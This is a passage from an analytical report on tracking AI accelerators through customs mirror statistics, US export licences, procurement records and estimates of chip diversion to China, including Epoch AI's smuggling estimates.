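| China and Hong Kong | 37 | 71 | 26% |
| European Union | 17 | 22 | 8% |
| Mexico | 8 | 17 | 6% |
| All others | 51 | 57 | 21% |

US and Chinese imports both roughly doubled, but Chinese imports jumped and then fell back within the half-year, while US imports kept rising. China and Hong Kong imported $18.7 billion of these goods in March 2025, more than twice as much as in February, but only $9.6 billion in June. The Fed economists attribute the jump to frontloading, or importing early to get ahead of expected restrictions. US imports reached $24.3 billion in July, nearly half of the world total for that month.

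Mexico's imports have grown mostly because it assembles products for the US market. In the first half of 2025, about 44% of US imports came directly from Taiwan, and a little over a third, or roughly $38 billion, came from Mexico. The Mexico figure is an estimate based on Fed data, which give the country's exports to the United States as a percentage of its GDP, and it uses a GDP of about $440 billion a quarter.

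Taiwan's records also show the shift towards the United States. Its exports of these goods to the United States rose from 8% of its GDP in the first quarter of 2025 to 14% in the second, while its exports of them to all other countries fell from 14% to 9%. Some of those other exports were parts for Mexican factories, so a larger share of Taiwan's output ended up in the United States than it exported there directly.

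### When two countries record the same trade differently

Every shipment between two countries should appear in the records of both. Analysts call these paired records mirror statistics, and comparing them is a way to find errors, or to fill a gap when one of the countries publishes nothing. The trade between Taiwan and the United States is the most important pair for accelerators. De Soyres and colleagues compared the two countries' figures for July 2025:

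| HS code | US record of imports from Taiwan ($ billion) | Taiwanese record of exports to the US ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 8.94 | 3.86 |
| 8471.80 | 1.02 | 4.63 |
| 8473.30 | 2.96 | 4.79 |
| Sum | 12.92 | 13.28 |

The US figure for 8471.50 is 2.3 times Taiwan's, and Taiwan's figure for 8471.80 is 4.5 times the US one, but the totals differ by less than 3%. The two customs offices most likely classified much the same goods under different codes. An analyst who treated 8471.50 as the code for AI servers would put their share of the trade at 69% using US data and 29% using Taiwan's.

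A single code can also give the wrong trend. Between April and May 2025, US imports from Taiwan under 8471.80 fell by 69%, from $2.96 billion to $0.91 billion, but imports under all three codes together rose by 22%. In Taiwan's records, exports under 8473.30 were almost five times as high in July as in June, while the three-code total grew by only 13%. In both cases, goods had probably moved from one code to another. The three-code total is therefore a better guide to the trend in accelerators, even though it includes more ordinary equipment than a single code does.

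The totals don't always match as closely as they did in July. In February 2025 Taiwan recorded $7.3 billion of exports and the United States only $5.3 billion of imports, whereas in January the US figure was higher. Timing probably explains part of the mismatch, since goods can leave in one month and clear customs in the next. Over the first seven months of 2025 the totals were $61.5 billion and $59.4 billion, a difference of about 3%.

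Timing can't explain the gap in 2024, when Taiwan recorded $54.5 billion and the United States $47.6 billion. A 15% gap over a whole year suggests that US customs put some of the goods under codes outside the three, or that some went to a country other than the one on the Taiwanese form. The two sides also name the partner country differently, since the exporter normally records the last destination it knows of, while the importer records where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese server reaches the United States through a warehouse in Singapore, Taiwan may record an export to Singapore and the United States an import from Taiwan.

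Some international trade datasets don't list Taiwan separately. BACI, which researchers produce by reconciling importers' and exporters' records, includes it in a group called "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified). World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that a search for Taiwan in BACI therefore returns nothing.

Mismatches can also be evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz uses one between Chinese and Malaysian records this way in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The US and Taiwanese figures are a reason for caution, because they differ by billions of dollars on a single code even though neither side has an obvious reason to hide its trade.

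### Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, by Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz, combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production to estimate where accelerators end up. Epoch released it in October 2026 and updated it in November. The customs-based shares in earlier comparisons come from this explorer. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States, about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% to all other countries combined.

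Those shares are very different from the shares of import value. In the first half of 2025, the United States accounted for only 39% of world imports under the three codes, and China and Hong Kong for 26%. To get from import values to shares of compute, an estimator has to remove other goods, avoid counting re-exports twice, convert dollars into H100e and add domestic production. The Federal Reserve's figures allow a rough version of this calculation, which shows how much each step can matter.

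A simple way to remove ordinary equipment from the customs figures is to assume that trade in it has stayed at the 2022 average and count only the increase. World imports in the first half of 2025 were $133 billion above that level. The US accounted for 49% of the increase, compared with 39% of total imports. China and Hong Kong together made up 28% of the increase. The assumption is crude, because trade in ordinary servers also changes and some of the 2022 imports were accelerators.

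More detailed customs data would allow a better filter based on value per kilogram, since many countries also record the weight of a shipment. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $330,000 it is worth about $2,500 per kilogram. An ordinary server that weighs 25 kilograms and costs $10,000 is worth $400 per kilogram. The filter is less useful for parts, because a small box of ordinary processors can also be worth a lot for its weight.

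Mexico's imports rose by $9 billion over their 2022 level, and most of those goods probably went on to the United States as parts of servers. Excluding Mexico from the world total raises the US share of the increase to 52%.

Subtracting a country's exports from its imports doesn't show how many accelerators stay there if the country assembles servers. Mexico imported $17 billion under the three codes in the first half of 2025 and exported about $38 billion to the United States alone, so its net imports were about minus $21 billion. This figure is negative because Mexican factories also use components classified under other codes, and because the value of a finished server includes the cost of assembly. Estimators have to track the accelerators themselves, for instance by assuming that nearly everything Mexico imports for servers leaves again.

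Subtracting exports from imports works better for a hub that only stores and forwards goods, because their value changes little there. But if a shipment arrives in December and leaves in January, the annual figures make the hub look like its final destination.

The same import value can represent very different amounts of compute. Subtracting about $1.5 billion for ordinary equipment (the monthly average for the first half of 2023) from US imports from Taiwan in July 2025 leaves $11.4 billion. If all of this was complete servers, which cost 38% more than the accelerators inside them, it would pay for roughly 295,000 H100s at the 2024 price of about $28,000 each. At about $37,200 per B200, it would pay for 222,000 B200s, or 555,000 H100e. The second estimate is almost double the first, and the HS codes don't show which accelerators the servers contained.

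The difference is even larger between countries that can buy different chips. The US increase in import value was 1.7 times that of China and Hong Kong. But an H20, which Nvidia designed for China, cost about $81,000 per H100e in 2024, compared with $28,000 for an H100 and $15,000 for a B200. If the increase for China and Hong Kong consisted entirely of H20 systems, the United States would have added five times as much compute by buying only H100s, or nine times as much by buying only B200s.

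Epoch AI's shares imply a ratio of about seven, which is within that range. The agreement supports the explorer only loosely, because Epoch AI's figures cover several years and China also imported many other goods under these codes. It does explain how China can have a quarter of the recorded imports but only a tenth of the compute.

Customs records omit accelerators made in China for Chinese data centres, because these chips never cross a border. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei and Cambricon sold about 560,000 H100e in 2025. If China's 10% share applied to the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of that year, China had about 2 million H100e, and Huawei and Cambricon's 2025 sales would make up more than a quarter of that total.

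Adding domestic production to the customs figures can also count chips twice. If a Chinese company imports finished silicon and packages it into an accelerator at home, the silicon may appear in the customs figures and the accelerator in the production figures. A similar problem arises in the US estimate when US factories assemble servers from imported baseboards. The customs record is enough in that case, and adding the factories' output would double the count.

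### Comparing the shares with other evidence

China's share of about 10% is slightly higher than Chinese owners' share of the world's compute, which is 8–9% in Epoch AI's figures when diverted accelerators are included. The two shares may be close because importers who break US export rules can still declare the goods honestly to Chinese customs. The estimates cover different periods, so the remaining difference is too small to interpret.

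The Fed data allow a rough estimate of the European Union's share of the 18% of world compute outside the United States and China. Excluding Mexico, the EU accounted for about a third of the increase in these other countries' import value. If it also had a third of their compute, it would have about 6% of the world's. Site data give a similar figure. In the Federal Reserve's July 2025 tally of Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, the EU had 30% of the capacity outside the United States and China, which would give it about 5% of the world total.

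Five or six per cent of 20 million H100e is 1 million to 1.2 million. This estimate is probably less certain than the US share, because the tally has low coverage and the calculation assumes that European and other buyers got the same compute per dollar. It still gives a plausible scale for a region where compute owners disclose little.

### Changing prices

Import values can rise without any more accelerators arriving. *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) links record US goods imports of $365 billion in October 2026 to the country's AI build-out. Part of the increase came from higher prices. US import prices for computers, peripherals and semiconductors were 26.5% higher that month than a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *US Imported Computer and Chip Prices Up a Record 26.5% in October*, 2026). If the value of a country's server imports had grown by 50% over that year and their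 prices had risen by 26.5%, the quantity would have grown by only 19%.

Import values corrected for inflation still don't measure compute, because newer accelerators do more arithmetic per dollar. Rising component prices make import values overstate growth in compute, while better chips make them understate it, so an estimator needs separate evidence on both. Using one fixed price per H100e for every year since 2022 would give too much weight to countries that bought early.

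### Hubs, warehouses and free-trade zones

Imported accelerators are not always installed where they arrive. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. They are equal to 600,000 H100e, more than half of what Chinese companies had officially bought by the end of 2025. A customs-based estimate could assign them to Hong Kong, where no data centre was using them, or to mainland China, which Beijing had not let them enter.

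If Beijing approves the shipments, mainland customs will record the same H200s as new imports. An analyst who adds Hong Kong's imports to the mainland's would then count them twice, for a total of 1.2 million accelerators. It is safest to add the two territories' imports, subtract the trade between them, and keep the stored accelerators separate from the installed base until there is evidence they are running.

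Free-trade zones cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Companies can store or process goods in these areas, often near ports, before paying import duty. Countries differ on whether goods count as imports when they enter a zone or only when they leave it for the domestic market. The United States publishes both versions. Its "general imports" include goods on arrival, and its "imports for consumption" include them once they leave the zone for the domestic market. A server that spends three months in a zone therefore appears in the two series three months apart, and one shipped abroad from the zone appears only in general imports.

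The route through a hub can also change quickly. In November 2026 Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with new US rules, according to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (seldon.report, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. Estimates that used past years to assume a fixed share of Singapore's imports went on to its neighbours would need a new assumption for the months after the halt.

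Customs data will show the effect only after a delay. The Federal Reserve note came out in February 2026, but its figures end in July 2025. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the compute added each month rises by about 70% over those seven months. Cumulative shares also respond slowly. A country that had received 4% of all compute since 2022 and then received nothing for six months would still have a large part of that share.

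Installation adds a further delay after the goods clear the border, and frontloading probably lengthens it. China and Hong Kong doubled their imports in March 2025, but their data centres probably did not have twice as many racks ready.

### Locating accelerators after they clear customs

Customs records are least reliable for locating accelerators when goods can move on without another declaration. The European Union is a customs union, so a server from Taiwan can clear customs in Rotterdam and continue by lorry to a data centre in Sweden. Dutch import figures then include accelerators that are in Sweden. Trade statisticians call this the Rotterdam effect.

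EU members collect data on trade with each other from businesses' own reports, but companies with little trade don't have to file them. When a cloud company moves its own servers between countries, there is also no sale, so the move may be easier to miss or value wrongly. The EU-wide total avoids this problem. For a single member state, an estimator should compare the customs figure with known sites and be especially careful if the country has large ports or airports.

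A national total also doesn't show where in the country the accelerators are. US import forms list a state of destination, but this can be the state where a warehouse or assembly plant is located. If a factory in Texas builds servers from imported baseboards and ships them to Tennessee, the import record still lists Texas. Using these records to divide the US total among states would overstate compute in the states where companies assemble and distribute servers.

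Some countries release records of individual shipments, often through commercial data companies, and these can include the importer's name. They are much more useful than totals by customs code, because researchers can use the name to find the company's leases, permits and customers. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that studies illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed International was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, importing $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. At the 2024 price of H100 servers, that would buy about 120,000 accelerators.

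Even when a customs record names the importer, that company may not own a data centre. It may be a distributor, or it may install the machines in a building it rents. A lease, a building permit or a customer's contract could then show where the machines went. The declared description can also be too vague to identify the accelerators, since "computer server" correctly describes both a web server and a machine with eight H100s.

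## What do export licences and procurement records add?

Customs records often describe a shipment only as computer servers, and the importer may not be the company that will run them. To apply for a US export licence, by contrast, an exporter has to give the accelerator's model, quantity and value, the destination country, the buyer, any companies that will handle the goods on the way, and the end user. Public procurement records sometimes also name the building where the accelerators will go. But neither a licence nor a contract shows that the accelerators arrived, so an estimator needs other evidence of delivery.

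### Which exports need a licence

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences for accelerators. Its rules cover the faster ones, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan using US technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on where the accelerators are going, where the buyer has its headquarters and, since 19 November 2026, who will use them remotely.

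*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the destinations that require a licence under the new rule. They are the countries in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and D:4 includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

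The headquarters test applies in every country. Exporters need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country (Holland & Knight, 2026). A Chinese company's German subsidiary therefore can't receive these accelerators without a licence, although a German company could.

The test for remote use is new. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, so a Malaysian data centre could buy accelerators and rent them to a Chinese company without a licence. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies from Macau or D:5 countries.

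BIS sets that threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. That many chips would need about 1.1 MW of IT power, so the rule covers rentals far smaller than a typical AI campus.

Licences cover only a small part of the world's compute. Accelerators that stay in the United States, about 72% of the total by Epoch AI's estimate, need no export licence, and neither do most of those going to Europe, Japan or South Korea. Slower chips can also be exempt. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a republished Reuters report, describes orders by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful card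 that Nvidia sells as compliant with the export rules. If the card needs no licence, even complete licensing records would leave out these orders.

### What the new rule requires companies to report

In its summary of the November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS mentions reporting only as the condition for an exemption, so the rule does not provide a full count of accelerators. Exporters can send accelerators to US-headquartered companies in the five newly listed countries without a licence "provided certain reporting requirements are met". According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the accelerators must report.

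The exemption could cover a large share of the accelerators in these countries, because US hyperscalers often build data centres abroad. For Malaysia, BIS should now receive reports on accelerators going to US companies and licence applications for those going to other companies. If the reports include quantities, BIS could combine them with records of licensed shipments to estimate how many accelerators have arrived since the rule took effect. It would still need another source for accelerators that arrived earlier, most of which probably needed no licence.

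Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more compute than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Their applications could give BIS evidence of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, which customs records can't show. The evidence would be incomplete because the rule exempts rentals below the threshold and commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show online shoppers.

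Researchers outside the government may see little of this information. US law normally keeps licence applications confidential, and BIS mostly publishes statistics that do not identify buyers.

### Approved for China but held in Hong Kong

On 19 November 2026, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee made a rare public release of licensing records for accelerators that Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell to China. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act, the law that governs the licences.

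The records cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), companies applied to sell 3,444,160 of these accelerators to China. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, across 21 applications. The approved accelerators included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

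The number requested is a poor guide even to the number BIS will approve. Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent in a single application, nearly three times as many as BIS approved for the company in the whole period.

The BIS records, whose summary is dated 11 May, list all the approved licences as "Approved, not shipped". The approved accelerators would be equivalent to about 880,000 H100e if they were all H200s, or 1.16 million if they were all MI325Xs, which have the same peak speed as AMD's MI300X. Counting them as deliveries would therefore add at least 80% to the compute that Chinese companies had officially bought by the end of 2025.

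Later evidence shows that some H200s were shipped. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "very few shipments". The same month, the technology publication The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. In November, Beijing had still not given permission for the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, but one person told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

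| Stage | Accelerators | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3,444,160 | BIS summary |
| Approved by BIS in the same period | 879,868 | BIS summary |
| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | Two people who spoke to Reuters |
| Possible total that Beijing would approve | Fewer than 200,000 | The Information |
| Obtained by each of several large companies | About 10,000 | One person who spoke to Reuters |

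If "several" means five companies, they had received about 50,000 H200s, or 6% of the number BIS approved. Other buyers had received small quantities through intermediaries, so the total was probably somewhat higher.

Kessler's statement is hard to reconcile with the stock in Hong Kong. If both are right, either most of the 600,000 arrived within four months of the hearing or some came by a route that he wasn't counting. The Reuters figure also depends on two unnamed people. Nvidia has confirmed only that it received some licences and has since stopped shipping H200s to China. It hasn't said how many it shipped before that.

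US and Chinese records may also differ on whether the H200s in Hong Kong have been delivered. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a licensed H200 has reached its destination country once it arrives at a Hong Kong warehouse. Mainland customs would not record it until it crossed the internal border.

### Other limits on a licence

An approved quantity is an upper limit on what the exporter may ship under that licence, and other conditions can lower it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved H200-class accelerators for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule limits total shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If all 879,868 approved accelerators were H200s, Nvidia would have to ship about 1.76 million H200s to US customers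 before it could deliver them all.

An analyst also can't add up licences without checking their dates and buyers. Licences normally last several years, so an approval from one year may lead to a delivery in the next. Two exporters may hold licences to supply the same data centre, although its owner intends to buy from only one.

Approvals in the Gulf show a similar delay. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised Saudi Arabia's Humain and the Emirati AI company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. G42 is a partner in Stargate UAE, which was still installing 35,000 accelerators almost a year later. These may be the accelerators approved for G42, in which case the approval accurately indicated the project's size but not when it would open.

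Licences also help to check announcements. Humain's approval covered only about 6% of the 600,000 accelerators in its long-term plan, and the company could not legally import the rest without further licences, regardless of its contracts with Nvidia. For countries that need licences, an estimator can therefore cap a forecast at the approved quantity, then look for shipments or operating sites to estimate how much of it has arrived.

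### How to read a procurement record

Governments and public universities usually have to publish what they buy. Their records follow a purchase from the first request to the finished machine, and each document gives different evidence:

| Document | What it usually gives | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | Required performance, site, budget and deadline | The supplier, the accelerator and whether the purchase goes ahead |
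| Contract award | Supplier and price, often with the model and quantity | The delivery date and, if the parties amend the contract, the quantity |
| Acceptance notice | The date when the buyer confirmed that the machine met its requirements | Later upgrades and retirement |

Tender notices often specify performance instead of a brand so that several suppliers can compete. Analysts then have to infer the type of accelerator from the technical requirements. For example, a request for 80 gigabytes of memory per accelerator would fit either an H100 or an A100, although an H100 is about three times as fast. A requirement for 8-bit arithmetic speed could distinguish them.

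If an award gives the model but not the quantity, analysts can roughly estimate the quantity from the price. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university's procurement result from 21 October listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each. At about the same time, according to AsiaOne, a seller was offering servers with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, or more than 750,000 yuan per accelerator. A contract for 4.4 million yuan would cover ten H200s at the first price but only about six at the second. The server price is higher partly because it includes processors, memory and other equipment. It was also an asking price, while the university's was a purchase price.

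The buyer's address on a procurement record may not be where the accelerators are installed. South Korea's government bought thousands of B200s that NHN Cloud and Kakao operate, so a record of the purchase could lead an analyst to a ministry instead of a data centre. Some governments buy computing time instead of accelerators. The IndiaAI Mission, for example, subsidises access to accelerators that belong to private companies. An analyst who adds those accelerators to the companies' own totals counts them twice.

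Cancelled orders are another risk. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in Southeast Asia in late 2026 that they could not ship servers already on order. Those customers were mostly private, but an export restriction can stop a public contract in the same way. An acceptance notice is therefore much stronger evidence than an award, especially if it comes with a count of installed accelerators.

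### Japan's ABCI 3.0

Public supercomputers are among the easiest AI systems to convert into H100e, because their operators usually publish both the hardware and its performance. One example is ABCI 3.0, which a Japanese national research institute runs for outside researchers and companies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists it with 6,128 Nvidia H200s and a peak of 6.22 exaflops at 16 bits (an exaflop is a million trillion operations per second). It opened to users in January 2025, so it belongs in Japan's operating total from that month.

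An H200 has a weight of one, which makes the conversion simple:

6,128 H200s × 1.00 = 6,128 H100e

The published performance provides a check. Because it is a 16-bit figure, the analyst has to divide it by the H100's 16-bit speed:

6.22e18 ÷ 9.89e14 = about 6,290 H100e

The two results differ by less than 3%, probably because the performance figure includes the servers' ordinary processors. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed instead would give about 3,140, half the correct total. A result close to twice the number of accelerators would suggest that the published figure assumed sparsity.

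When an operator publishes only a machine's performance figure, the analyst can use the same division to produce the estimate itself. This is less reliable because the ratio between 8-bit and 16-bit speed varies between chips. The analyst should also check whether a new machine has replaced an older one at the same site, since the old accelerators may no longer be part of the installed base.

### What C4ADS found in Chinese records

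Procurement records can also reveal accelerators that buyers were not supposed to have. In *Covert Compute*, published in September 2026, C4ADS searched Chinese government records for restricted Nvidia chips at universities and research institutions. It found at least 56, worth $1.7 million, bought between July 2025 and January 2026.

The chips were easy to miss because buyers had bundled them into contracts worth millions of dollars, which they awarded to companies without the usual credentials. A search by contract title or total value would probably have missed many of them. The average price of about $30,000 per chip is within the range for an H100, but the restricted chips could include several models, so converting them into H100e requires the model named in each record.

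C4ADS also used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments, made between 2023 and 2025, were worth about $13.4 million. If all the chips were in H100 servers at $330,000 each, that would be about 41 servers, or 325 accelerators. The two counts cover different periods and could overlap, so adding them would not give a reliable total.

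C4ADS says its findings are almost certainly an undercount. The search of government records covered only about six months, and the researchers counted a chip only if a document or trade record explicitly mentioned it. That rule makes each case more credible but excludes contracts that specify just "AI servers". Similarly, Crawford reports that Chinese financing records list up to 764 AI servers and computing modules, many at a large site in Shanghai, without identifying the chips inside.

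The results are therefore good evidence that restricted accelerators reached Chinese institutions, and of how some got there, but not of how many arrived. Together, the 56 chips and the roughly 325 in the shipments would be less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 diverted H100e. Scaling up C4ADS's count would require knowing what share of purchases appears in public records and what share of those records names the chip. Both shares probably differ between universities and companies.

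### Why public tenders miss most compute

Private companies, including the five US hyperscalers that owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, do not have to publish tenders. Prabhakar and colleagues found that public sources rarely give a full inventory of private clusters, so they present the facilities they could document as examples of a country's infrastructure, not as a full count.

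The largest public machines make up a small share of their region's compute. Germany's JUPITER has 23,536 accelerators of the H100's generation, or about 2% of the 1 million to 1.2 million H100e that customs and site data suggest for the EU. If Japan had only 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or 200,000 H100e, ABCI 3.0 would account for about 3% of Japan's total.

As with site data, uneven coverage can distort rankings. If two countries have the same amount of compute, but the government owns 20% of it in the first and 2% in the second, a count based on tenders would show ten times as much compute in the first.

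Combining public and private disclosures can still overstate the government's share of accelerators. In South Korea, the government had received 10,104 accelerators by late 2026, while the main private entries on the State of AI list came to about 6,500. On these figures, the government would own about 60% of the country's accelerators, but much of that share is probably due to the government having to account for its purchases when companies do not.

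Procurement records are best for setting a minimum. An estimator can enter accepted public machines individually, with their type, number and opening date, then use other evidence for the private remainder. If that evidence is a total based on sales or customs data, the estimator should first subtract the public machines, which the total already includes.

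## How are accelerators that official records miss counted?

Licences, customs forms and sales records usually give the destination that an exporter or buyer declared. When accelerators are diverted, meaning moved somewhere else in breach of export rules, totals based on these records overstate compute in the declared destination and understate it in the real one, but the world total stays the same.

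Chinese financing records list an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack in Shanghai as security for a $14 million loan. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, says it shipped racks to Malaysia under a licence. The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer* adds that Gigabyte traced the equipment to a customer there and doesn't know how it reached Shanghai. A count based on licences would put the rack's 72 accelerators, or about 180 H100e, in Malaysia. If the loan records are accurate, moving them to China's total changes the difference between the two countries by about 360 H100e.

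The same counting error matters more for a country with less compute. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 diverted H100e is roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025, but less than 5% of the US total. It is also often unclear which country's total the diverted chips should be subtracted from. Much of the public evidence concerns Southeast Asia, but Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

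An analyst should add diverted accelerators to China's total only if that total leaves them out. Totals based on official purchases leave them out, but totals based on Chinese customs records may already include some.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. The estimate covers only accelerators that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The paper estimates the quantity in two ways, because every diverted accelerator has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China.

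The diversion estimate starts with cases from 2024 and 2025 described in indictments, court records and investigative reporting, excluding attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 accelerators, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that compute. One is a US prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro (about 141,000 H100e), and the other concerns the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (about 111,000).

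These figures may be too high, because prosecutors have not yet proved many of the allegations and some accelerators may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. Other passages suggest that most of the servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing accelerators did. It then multiplies the total by a general accuracy factor with a median of 80%.

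Finally, the researchers divide by their estimate of the share of diversion that investigators and journalists have detected. They use a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the top of the range as 60%. They base the median on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). They expect diversion to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments.

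Using the midpoints for the two large cases gives a rough version of the calculation:

141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000 from other cases = about 191,000 H100e

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = about 610,000 H100e

The full model, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the rough calculation gives 190,000 at 80% and 1.5 million at 10%, almost the same range. The detection rate is therefore by far the most important assumption, but the evidence for it comes mostly from other crimes.

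The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of accelerators each sells. Selling them is legal within China, so sellers can look for customers openly and journalists can find them. For 2024, the model uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 accelerators a year. Middle values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 accelerators each give a total of 120,000. Epoch AI assumes about 82% of diverted accelerators pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000. The total is sensitive to a few large sellers, since one at the top of the range would sell as many accelerators as about seven typical ones.

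For both years together, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Adding the two estimates would count the same accelerators twice, so Epoch AI averages random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because it is based on more specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long upper tail, and a very high draw from either one raises the average.

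Averaging also narrows the range: the combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than the lower limit of either method. The narrower range is reasonable only if the two methods' errors are independent, but both rely partly on the same journalism, and Epoch AI thinks some of the same accelerators appear in both sets of evidence. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

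Researchers disagree about whether the known cases set a minimum. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that they do. Epoch AI says its total for these cases is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Its view is easier to defend for the 282,000 figure, because if only the $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China and none of the missing Megaspeed accelerators did, the known cases would come to about 60,000 H100e.

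### Why other estimates differ

CNAS (2025) published an earlier estimate for 2024, citing reports of large-scale diversion by six news outlets. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, then used it to project a figure for 2025. Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians:

| Year | Estimate | Accelerators | H100e | H100e per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
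| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher in number of accelerators but 47% higher in H100e, so much of the disagreement is about which models reached China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that 83% of the accelerators were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67% and a larger share of A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed more B200s and B300s than ChinaTalk did. Some evidence supports this assumption, as the Supermicro indictment includes B200s and the Financial Times described the B200 as the most widely available model on the grey market.

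All these medians lie within the other estimates' ranges, but this only weakly confirms them. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. The ranges are also very wide, with CNAS's published range for 2024 running from 20,000 to 800,000 accelerators.

Nanos and colleagues gave a higher figure in December 2026, saying that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If this is IT power, it would power about 1.06 million H100s or about 720,000 GB200-generation accelerators, which are equivalent to 1.8 million H100e. If it is facility power at sites with a peak PUE of 1.4, the range falls to 750,000 to 1.3 million H100e.

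Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, which could explain much of the gap between its median and this figure. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 alone. At about $51,000 per B200 in a complete server, that would buy roughly 215,000 accelerators, or 540,000 H100e. Adding these to Epoch AI's median gives 1.2 million H100e, within the range that 1.5 GW implies.

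SemiAnalysis compares the number of accelerators leaving the supply chain with the number in data centres outside China, and finds that many are missing. This method can detect diversion that no journalist or prosecutor has noticed, but an error in either count can be mistaken for diversion. Makers had sold roughly 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026. Missing 3% of these in data centres or warehouses outside China would create an apparent shortfall of about 1.3 million H100e.

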